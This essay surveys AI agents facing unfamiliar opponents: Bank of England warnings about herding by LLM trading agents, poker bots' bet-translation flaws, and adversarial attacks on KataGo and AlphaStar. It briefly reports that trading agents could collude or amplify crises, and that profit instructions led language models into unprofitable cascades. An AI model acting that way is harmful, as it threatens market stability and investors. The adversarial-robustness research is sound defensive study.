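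Brunnermeier (2026) is less optimistic about human traders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, he argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or anticipate the agents. Human traders would then face counterparts outside their model class, while the AI agents would not. He recommends separating markets so that some can still run on human traders. His argument is about what could happen, and the Wharton simulations support only part of it, since they show programs exploiting one predictable habit.

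### Official warnings and the evidence so far

In a speech on June 30, 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability warned that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). But Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, although this could change quickly.

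Breeden said the Bank of England was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent cause herding. The work might also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents or adding "kill switches" that stop trading across a whole market.

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, though he named herding as a potential risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment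 that month also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

Language-model agents already manage real money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) names several services that offer them, and reports that Democrats on a US congressional committee sent the SEC 13 questions in June about herding and correlated trades by such agents. But neither that paper nor Breeden's speech identifies a loss that language-model traders caused by acting alike. The OECD's AI incident monitor describes the harm as plausible in its entry on Breeden's warning, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). A small episode could be hard to recognise, since outsiders rarely know which program placed an order. The funds that lost money in August 2007 did not use language models.

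There is also some evidence that language models copy other traders less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which traders receive a private hint about an asset's value and can see what others have done. Researchers first ran it with financial professionals and later with language models. The models followed their own hint 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades, in which traders ignore their own hints and follow the crowd, appeared in up to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'.

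Instructions to maximise profit weakened this independence. The models began to join profitable cascades, though they still passed up most of them, and they also joined more unprofitable ones. The experiment measures only whether models copy what they see others do. It does not test Breeden's worry that two agents running on the same model might sell at the same moment without observing each other.

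On ordinary days, funds that run similar contrarian strategies reduce price swings by buying shares that others are selling and selling shares that others are buying. Khandani and Lo suggest that the growth of such trading may help explain why US share prices became less volatile in the decade before 2007. The funds stopped having this effect when many of them had to cut their positions in the same week.

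## Poker programs facing bets they had not planned for

Outsiders seldom know the rules a trading program follows, so explanations of market disruptions remain partly guesswork. The evidence about poker programs is better because researchers can go through a program's logs hand by hand and sometimes look up what it would do with any cards.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five public cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. A player can fold, which gives up the chips already bet (the pot), call, which matches the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand wins. Before each hand, one player must put in a "big blind" and the other half as much. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses an average of 750.

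In no-limit poker, a player may bet any number of chips, up to all they have. With the usual 20,000 chips and a big blind of 100, there are nearly 20,000 possible first raises. In 2015, researchers essentially solved a simpler version with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points, using over 900 years of processor time. The no-limit game is far too large to solve this way, so programs relied on the solution to a smaller game that allowed only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot, and grouped similar hands together.

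### Claudico's missing chips

From April 24 to May 8, 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, at a casino in Pittsburgh. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). To reduce the role of luck, the professionals played in pairs, and each partner received the cards that Claudico held against the other. The professionals won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The result was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95, so luck alone would produce a gap this large between equally good players 5 to 10 percent of the time.

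An earlier version of Claudico had won the 2014 computer poker competition, beating every other entrant by a significant margin. But those entrants mostly played fixed strategies, while the professionals looked for weaknesses, and one was how Claudico handled bets that were not on its list.

Programmers call the conversion of a real bet into a listed one action translation. Claudico chose at random between the two nearest listed sizes. If A is the smaller size, B the larger and x the actual bet, all as fractions of the pot, the probability of treating the bet as A was

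f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)).

Suppose the opponent bets 100 chips into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2, and the nearest options are no bet at all (a "check") and a quarter of the pot. Then

f(0.2) = (0.25 − 0.2)(1 + 0) / ((0.25 − 0)(1 + 0.2)) = 0.05/0.30 = 1/6.

When the opponent bets 100 chips, the program treats the bet as a check one time in six, which leaves its version of the pot 100 chips short. Otherwise it treats the bet as 125 chips.

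Such errors can grow over a hand. Suppose the listed sizes are half the pot and the full pot, and the opponent bets 70 percent of the pot in each of three rounds. The formula gives a 53 percent chance of rounding each bet down. The table shows the pot if the program rounds down and calls every time.

| | Actual bet | Bet in the smaller game | Actual pot after the call | Pot in the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
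| Before the betting | – | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First bet | 700 | 500 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Second bet | 1,680 | 1,000 | 5,760 | 4,000 |
| Third bet | 4,032 | 2,000 | 13,824 | 8,000 |

The program rounds all three bets down about one time in seven, and all three up about one time in ten. When it rounds some up and others down, the errors partly cancel out.

In one hand against the professionals, Claudico folded an ace and a four of the same suit after investing nearly 10,000 of its 20,000 chips. It had rounded down the opponent's raise, so the strategy it looked up assumed an investment of only about 7,000. Calling for the remaining 10,000 would have created a pot of 40,000, so a call was profitable if Claudico won more than 25 percent of the time. Against the opponent's pair of nines, it would have won about 33 percent. With only 7,000 invested, the call would have cost 13,000 and the break-even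 point would have been 32.5 percent, which makes the fold look reasonable.

In another hand, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest listed amount. Claudico had only about a 3 percent chance of treating this as a call, but it did, and later folded a strong hand after putting in about three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried reviewed the logs of both hands with Polk, who agreed that the folds would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico assumed.

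Claudico could make these mistakes without misjudging the professionals' characters, because its model class left out certain bets. When it faced one, it lost track of the state of the game, including how many of its own chips were in the pot. Polk considered this its biggest weakness. Ganzfried warns that rare errors like these add up against people who know about them and try to cause them, but two hands are not enough to tell how much of Claudico's 732,713-chip loss came from such errors.

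Claudico calculated a new strategy during play for the last betting round, using the correct pot size. Polk thought this was the strongest part of its game. The calculation could not undo a mistaken fold in an earlier round.

### Unplanned bets or grouped cards?

Competition results had not shown how easy these programs were to beat. In the 2016 computer competition, the top three programs finished less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the second- and third-placed programs, Slumbot and Act1, and two earlier programs called Hyperborean, but not the winner.

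Local best response tests a poker program by using the program's own strategy to infer its cards. Before the first bet, the program is equally likely to hold any pair of private cards. After each of the program's actions, the tester looks up how often the program would have acted that way with each pair, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The tester then chooses the action with the highest expected profit, assuming that nobody bets again. A perfect opponent would plan further ahead, so the tester's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

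The table shows how much the tester won, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bets it could make. Full Cards is an additional test program that distinguishes every hand of cards but plans only for bets equal to the pot or to all of a player's chips.

| Bets open to the tester | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only folding and calling | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
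| The pot or all chips, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Even after allowing for chance, each of the four competition programs could lose more than 3,180 units per hand, which is more than four times as much as a program that always folded would lose.

Lisý and Bowling blame the grouping of cards more than unplanned bets. Most of the tester's winnings came from bets that the programs had nearly always planned for. Against the 2014 Hyperborean, it won 4,789 using only sizes on that program's list, and letting it choose from 56 sizes did not increase its winnings. Card grouping also caused problems for Claudico, which once bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a very weak hand when three spades were showing. A weak hand that included a spade would have been a better bluff, because the opponent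 would have been less likely to hold a strong flush (five cards of one suit). But Claudico's last-round calculation put both kinds of weak hand in the same group.

In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) blames translation and calls random rounding a "Band-Aid on a bullet wound". The Full Cards results support this. The tester lost 536 units per hand when it kept to planned bets and won 2,403 when it could use others. Even a perfect opponent limited to planned bets could win only 90. Random rounding helped a little, reducing the tester's winnings from 2,403 to about 1,981.

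For the competition programs, Lisý and Bowling have the better case, because those programs could be beaten badly using only bets the programs had planned for. Schmid is right about programs that no longer group cards. Memory is limited, so a program with finer card groups can plan for fewer bets, and fixing one weakness makes the other worse. The table doesn't show exactly how much each weakness contributes, because a tester that planned further ahead might find bigger weaknesses of either kind.

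Opponents can exploit the program's card grouping while staying within its model class, so only the betting problem involves a counterpart outside that class. Real opponents also lack the tester's access to the program's strategy. The professionals beat Claudico by about 92 units per hand, far less than the thousands of units per hand in these tests, and Kim told Ganzfried that the professionals' analysis showed Claudico profited from its very large bets.

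### Solving the hand again with the real bet

A better remedy is to replace rounding with nested subgame solving. When the opponent makes an unplanned bet, the program builds a new small game that starts from the actual pot and includes the actual bet. It solves this game in real time and plays the solution. If the opponent makes another unplanned bet, the program repeats the process.

The rest of a poker hand can't be solved separately from what came before. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a coin game in which only Player 1 sees how the coin lands. Player 1 can sell the coin, gaining 50 cents if it landed heads and losing 50 cents if it landed tails, or make Player 2 guess. A correct guess costs Player 1 a dollar, and a wrong one earns Player 1 a dollar. Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time, because Player 1 then does no better by asking for a guess than by selling,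 whichever side came up. If the sale values of heads and tails were swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the rules for guessing would be the same.

A program can take a shortcut by assuming that its opponent has followed the strategy it calculated in advance. Suppose that in a coin game, this strategy has Player 1 ask Player 2 to guess three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. Player 2 would conclude that heads is more likely and always guess it. Player 1 could then sell the coin whenever it lands heads and ask for a guess whenever it lands tails, earning an average of 75 cents instead of nothing. The shortcut fails because it relies on a model of how Player 1 behaved earlier.

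Safer methods drop that assumption. For each hand the opponent might hold, they let the opponent either play the new game or leave and take what the hand was worth before. If the program's new strategy let any hand win more than that, the opponent would stay in with it, which steers the solver away from such strategies. After an unplanned bet, the program must estimate these values from its original small game, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. They can be accurate even when the strategy is poor. In one shortened version of hold'em, a small game 0.02 percent the size of the full game gave the second player's expected winnings as 35 units per hand, close to the correct figure of 37. Yet a perfect opponent could beat the strategies from that small game by 21 to 112 units.

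Brown and Sandholm measured the gain from re-solving in another shortened game, in which one player could bet 50, 75 or 100 percent of the pot but the program had planned only for 50 and 100. The program's exploitability was 1,465 units per hand with Claudico's rounding formula and 119 with the best re-solving method. The shortcut did nearly as well here, at 148, but it is unreliable. When they used it to refine a strategy with grouped cards, exploitability in one case rose from 41 to 397.

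The program Libratus used nested subgame solving from the third betting round onwards. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four professionals, including Kim and Les from the Claudico match, and won by 147 units per hand. The result was highly significant. Libratus differed from Claudico in other ways, so comparing the two matches doesn't isolate the effect of re-solving. The controlled test is better evidence of that effect.

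DeepStack, a program that Schmid helped build, re-solves at every decision and never translates a bet. The local best response tester lost to it by 383 to 775 units per hand, depending on which bets the tester was allowed to make. These losses don't prove that DeepStack is hard to exploit, since the tester also lost to Full Cards until it could use unplanned bets, but those bets didn't help it against DeepStack.

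*RL-CFR* (2024), a paper on improving the list of bets to include, described both rounding and re-solving as common. The opponent in the *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) is a program that plays both two-player and multiplayer formats. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), this program beats Slumbot by 194 units per hand over 150,000 hands, with a margin of error of 41.

Re-solving works well in poker because the rules define every legal bet, so a program can detect an unplanned bet as soon as it appears and add that exact bet to its model. The pricing programs that ignored their rivals had no such signal that their models were missing something.

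### Why a third player matters

Neither Libratus nor DeepStack needs to predict its opponent's habits, because a perfect equilibrium strategy for two-player poker would at least break even on average against any opponent. One seat has a small advantage, but the players alternate seats. Real programs only approximate such a strategy and its guarantee.

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees at least breaking even on average. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a dollar. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and everyone breaks even on average. But if two of the players start always showing heads, the one who keeps tossing a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of a dollar per round.

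The two players who always show heads need not be conspiring, and neither has a reason to change, because each earns an average of 50 cents per round. If only one of them always showed heads, the coin tosser would still break even, so the loss comes from their habits combined. When one player's mistake costs a second player money, a third can collect it. No strategy guarantees that a player will lose less than a dollar per round on average, since the other two could both choose whichever side that player shows less often. To do better, the player has to predict what they will show. Multiplayer poker programs can still play very well, but the two-player guarantee doesn't explain their success.

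### Profiting from weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy also misses points it could win by exploiting an opponent's mistakes. If a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, always playing paper wins 0.25 points per game on average, while the equilibrium strategy averages zero. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the player who always plays paper loses every game.

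*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a compromise called a restricted Nash response. The program finds an equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which its opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the program most. The result is ordinary equilibrium play if p is 0 and the best response to the model if p is 1. For rock-paper-scissors with p at 0.8, the strategy is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third.

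| Strategy | Average result against the expected opponent | Average result against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Restricted Nash response, p = 0.8 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always-paper strategy in one third of games, equilibrium play in the rest | +0.08 | −0.33 |

The restricted response wins twice as much as the simple mixture at the same risk. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the model.

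The test of the method used hold'em with fixed bet sizes and measured results in thousandths of the smaller bet. One opponent, A60, was so weak that a best response to a model of its play won 2,170 units per hand. The same strategy lost to all seven other programs in the test, by 305 to 701 units. A restricted response to A60, with exploitability held to about 100 units, won 582 against it, but beat three of the other seven programs, and its worst loss was 45. A program close to equilibrium won 93 against A60.

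A player rarely has a model of the exact opponent it will meet. Johanson and colleagues therefore prepared a set of best responses and a set of restricted responses to four programs, and used UCB, the rule from the pricing experiments, to choose a response from the set during matches. Against two other programs, the restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while the best responses did poorly. Two programs are a small sample, but both were competition entrants developed independently of the researchers.

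*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a more recent method that calculates the worst-case loss of each complete strategy before playing it and rejects any that exceeds a set budget. A wrong model of the opponent can reduce the program's profit, but its expected loss stays within the budget. Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. Against one opponent, a restricted response with p at 0.5 captured 46 percent of the best response's gain with 6 percent of its exploitability. Mixing equilibrium play with a best response exceeded the budget 13.6 times over. The method needs an exact worst-case calculation, which limits it to games small enough to solve.

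Opponents can also change their behaviour mid-match, which makes the record of earlier hands misleading. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program depart from a safe strategy only within a set limit, and returns it to that strategy when recent play no longer resembles earlier play. In Leduc hold'em, this raised the program's expected result against weak opponents by 0.072 and lowered it by 0.013 against the opponent that hurt it most.

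In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to recognise weak play from the record of previous hands. They trained it against earlier versions of itself and a set of simple programs with faults such as raising almost every time or folding too often. They then tested it against those simple programs and others it had not faced in training. The table gives average winnings in big blinds per hand and as a share of the average that perfect responses to each opponent would earn.

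| | AlphaExploitem | Share of the maximum | Equilibrium play | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, training opponents | 1.10 | 72% | 0.41 | 27% |
| Leduc, unfamiliar opponents | 1.16 | 60% | 0.53 | 28% |
| Kuhn, training opponents | 0.38 | 94% | 0.08 | 19% |
| Kuhn, unfamiliar opponents | 0.10 | 49% | 0.04 | 19% |

Murgoci and colleagues write that AlphaExploitem exploits unfamiliar opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc, it won slightly more against unfamiliar opponents, but they were easier to exploit, and it took a smaller share of the winnings available. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards, its share fell by almost half. It still did much better than equilibrium play against both kinds of opponent in both games. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, its winnings against unfamiliar Leduc opponents fell to 0.52, about the same as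 equilibrium play.

Most of the unfamiliar opponents were variations on the same kinds of weak play, and nearly all followed a fixed strategy. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen against an opponent that folded too often for fifty hands to provoke reckless bluffs and then began calling them.

Murgoci and colleagues present AlphaExploitem's nearly break-even result against an equilibrium opponent as evidence of robust play, but this evidence is weak because an equilibrium opponent doesn't look for mistakes to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against equilibrium play, but loses every game to someone who always chooses paper. A stronger test would use an opponent trained specifically to beat the program, as researchers have done with Go programs.

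## Go and StarCraft programs beaten by unfamiliar play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Like two-player poker, Go is a zero-sum game in which programs only approximate perfect play. It has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for anyone to calculate how exploitable a program is, but researchers can train an opponent to beat the program and count the opponent's wins.

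*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent that used unfamiliar play to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, in 97 percent of games. The opponent loses to amateurs, even though KataGo plays better than any human professional when given enough computing time.

### How KataGo learns and looks ahead

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the program in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and picks a better move than the network would alone. KataGo plays many games against itself this way. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search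 chose and the winner of each game, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

KataGo's search uses KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's replies. This is accurate in self-play, because the opponent is a copy of KataGo. In a match against a different player, the search still models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would.

At each position, the usual rule explores the move with the highest value of

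average result so far + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant. The rule resembles the UCB formula from the pricing experiments, except that moves which the network considers unlikely get a smaller bonus.

Suppose it is the opponent's turn, and the network assigns one reply a probability of almost 1 and gives the opponent a 10 percent chance of winning after it. It assigns another reply a probability of 0.1 percent and an initial winning chance of 1 percent. With c equal to 1, the search first tries the unlikely reply after about 10,000 steps at that position. If that reply actually wins, a shorter search will miss it.

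### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its losses. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

The adversary's search used its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This model of KataGo was slightly wrong because it left out KataGo's search, but it worked well enough. An exact model would have had to repeat that search at every step, which would have taken an enormous amount of computation.

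An adversary that always loses learns little about how to win, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker KataGo network. Once it won often enough, they moved it to a later network, and eventually they gave KataGo more search steps per move.

The first successful adversary exploited the way computers score Go. It led KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the official computer rules, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

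The second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates board positions. Training it took about 2,200 GPU days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary used 600 search steps per move.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 4,096 search steps. At 10 million steps, a move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The result at 10 million steps is uncertain because it comes from only 50 games, but it rules out a practical amount of extra search as a solution.

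### A ring of stones that looks safe

The adversary first builds a small group. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones eventually join in a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside or some of those outside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The ring can contain dozens of stones, and losing it usually decides the game.

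The loss becomes unavoidable several turns before the ring is captured. Suppose KataGo needs five moves to capture the inner group, and the ring has five empty points left around it. If it is KataGo's turn, it can win the race by starting immediately. If it plays elsewhere, the adversary fills one point and needs only four more moves, while KataGo still needs five. KataGo can then no longer save the ring by capturing the inner group.

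For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In one game on the researchers' web page *Positional adversarial training*, a later version of KataGo had its last chance to save its ring at move 210. The adversary captured the ring at move 217, although KataGo was using 65,536 search steps per move.

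KataGo's search assumes that its opponent is a copy of KataGo, which probably makes the mistake worse. A copy would also evaluate the ring as safe and be unlikely to attack it, so the search gives low priority to the moves that the adversary plans to make. But the underlying problem is that the network misjudges the position. More search reduces the adversary's wins because it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, where even a flawed network can evaluate the result correctly.

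Nobody fully understands why the network misjudges rings. Wu attributes this to rules of thumb that it learned from ordinary groups and applies to shapes that rarely occur in self-play. Players use one such rule to judge whether a point enclosed by a group is a secure "eye", which the opponent cannot fill, by checking the point's four diagonal neighbours. This rule can fail when the group loops back on itself. In Wu's example, it makes a ring look weaker than it is, whereas KataGo overestimated its ring's strength in these games. The example therefore shows how a local rule can fail on a ring but doesn't explain this error.

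Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar until the 26th layer, where a few components differed sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same components, so they are probably involved in the mistake.

KataGo can represent every position in these games, since all the moves are legal, but it misjudges some of them because of the games it trained on. Unlike a poker program facing a bet size that isn't on its list, it gets no signal that the position is unfamiliar, and its predicted chance of winning stays high.

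### Winning without playing well

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's losses to amateurs are good evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go overall.

The weakness also exists in other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, even though it wrongly predicted that they would play like KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players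 have since used the attack against several programs.

A separate team exploited a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo extends. According to Wang and colleagues, that team's adversary won 90 percent of games when the copy played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 search steps per move.

### Defences that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the new KataGo, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games, according to the project's page on *Early adversarial training*. But the adversary started winning again after the researchers trained it further against the improved network. It still built rings, though in a different part of the board.

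In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
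| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The percentages show that every defended program remained vulnerable, even with far more search than it needed to play at or near a superhuman level. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training.

Wu added examples of the newer attacks to KataGo's training in early 2024, before the May 2024 network. An adversary still beat that network by building larger rings. Another adversary exploited a weakness unrelated to rings by setting up positions in which the December 2023 network gave away two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

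In their nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to beat that adversary. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. A new adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions still won 81 percent of games at 512 search steps, although its training used less than 5 percent as much computing as the defended program's. At 4,096 steps, it won only 4 percent. Repeated training increased the computing needed for an attack, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won games at 65,536 steps.

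Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that most of its layers combine information from nearby points, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program, which learned from its own games, was the first transformer to play Go at a professional level, but it had the same weakness. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 steps without extra training.

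This rules out convolution as the sole cause and makes self-play a more likely one. A program that plays only copies of itself gains little from building rings that those copies can't attack effectively. But Tseng and colleagues did not test strong programs trained in other ways, so they could not rule out a problem with neural networks more generally.

### KataGo's position in 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved". Examples cannot cover all the ways that the size of the ring, the empty points around each group and the fights between neighbouring groups can combine. People can usually learn the idea from a few examples.

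KataGo was still being trained in 2026, and a very strong new network was announced on its website in April. The program has since gained transformer networks, which make fewer mistakes in complicated fights, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. That is evidence of better ordinary play, but the most recent network attacked in Tseng and colleagues' published work is from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the newer networks would resist an adversary trained against them.

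Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a handicap of two extra stones, but his victory doesn't settle this either. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that KataGo had to move within 20 seconds in the deciding game, while Shin had five hours. Because of the handicap, Shin started that game with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning, and it was mostly a contest over territory without fierce fighting. His win looks like strong ordinary play under favourable conditions rather than a ring attack.

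### Were the attackers' conditions fair?

The attackers had unlimited tries against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and few real opponents could practise for millions of moves that way. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often KataGo would lose to an ordinary opponent who happened to play strangely.

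The conditions are realistic, though, for an opponent who wants to find a weakness. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it privately, and most programs in use don't change between updates. The search for a weakness takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once. Pelrine learned the attack from recorded games and then beat programs that the adversary had never trained against.

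Pelrine needed over 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later ring attacks, but only three to reproduce the larger-ring attack against a version of KataGo using 4,096 search steps. He reproduced the gift attack only when KataGo used a single search step, and several attempts at 256 and 512 steps failed.

A program that kept learning from its losses would be harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. Their results are somewhat encouraging, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Faster ways of finding attacks could therefore help defenders, who need many different examples.

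### AlphaStar and the returning transport

The StarCraft professional MaNa found a weakness in DeepMind's program AlphaStar with far fewer tries. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, seeing only the areas near their own units. AlphaStar had beaten MaNa and another professional, TLO, 5–0 each. In January 2019, MaNa played a new version in a live exhibition game and won.

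MaNa repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a few units carried in a warp prism, a flying transport. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army home to defend, then sent it out again when the transport withdrew. This gave MaNa time to build up a force. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, credits MaNa's win to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, heavy units that defeated AlphaStar's Stalkers.

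AlphaStar defended when its base was under threat and attacked when it wasn't, and each decision could have made sense on its own. But MaNa controlled when the threat appeared. A player who expected the transport to return could have left a few units at home. One participant in the discussion under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1* pointed out that the program did respond to the transport, but so consistently that MaNa could exploit it. As a result, AlphaStar dithered, which is the mildest form of freezing, and MaNa gained from it each time.

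DeepMind's team pointed to other differences. Packt Hub quotes the team as saying that the new version had trained for only seven days and used a camera, so it could no longer see all the visible parts of the map at once. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* also stresses that AlphaStar lost when it no longer had this wider view. The camera might have contributed to the dithering too, because the program had to divide its attention between its army and its base.

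According to DeepMind, the camera version was almost as strong as the earlier version on an internal leaderboard. This makes the camera a less convincing explanation for the loss, but an internal rating could miss a weakness that the other programs on the leaderboard could not exploit. One game is not enough to separate the effects of the camera, the short training and the predictable response. The training details DeepMind gave also don't explain the army's movements on their own.

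### Training partners that look for weaknesses

DeepMind (2019) later reported that a new version had reached Grandmaster level, the top league of human players. It also said that ordinary self-play can make a program "chase its tail". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that learns to beat its latest version might switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but the program never gets harder to exploit.

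Training a program against a mixture of its older versions helps, because it has to keep beating strategies it has stopped using. But those versions were all trained to win in general, and their play may never have tested for unusual weaknesses. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a training "league" that also contained exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

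Some exploiters played only against the main programs. They didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general, so they could specialise in a surprise attack that a careful opponent would easily stop. Others looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The researchers saved copies of the exploiters as permanent opponents and periodically reset the originals to find new weaknesses.

The main programs practised most against the opponents they beat least often. One version of the rule for choosing opponents gives each one a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the share of games the program wins against it and a larger p puts more emphasis on difficult opponents. With p equal to 2, an opponent the program beats 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 0.01, and one it beats 20 percent of the time gets 0.64. The program therefore meets the difficult opponent 64 times as often, and a successful exploiter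 keeps appearing until the program learns to beat it.

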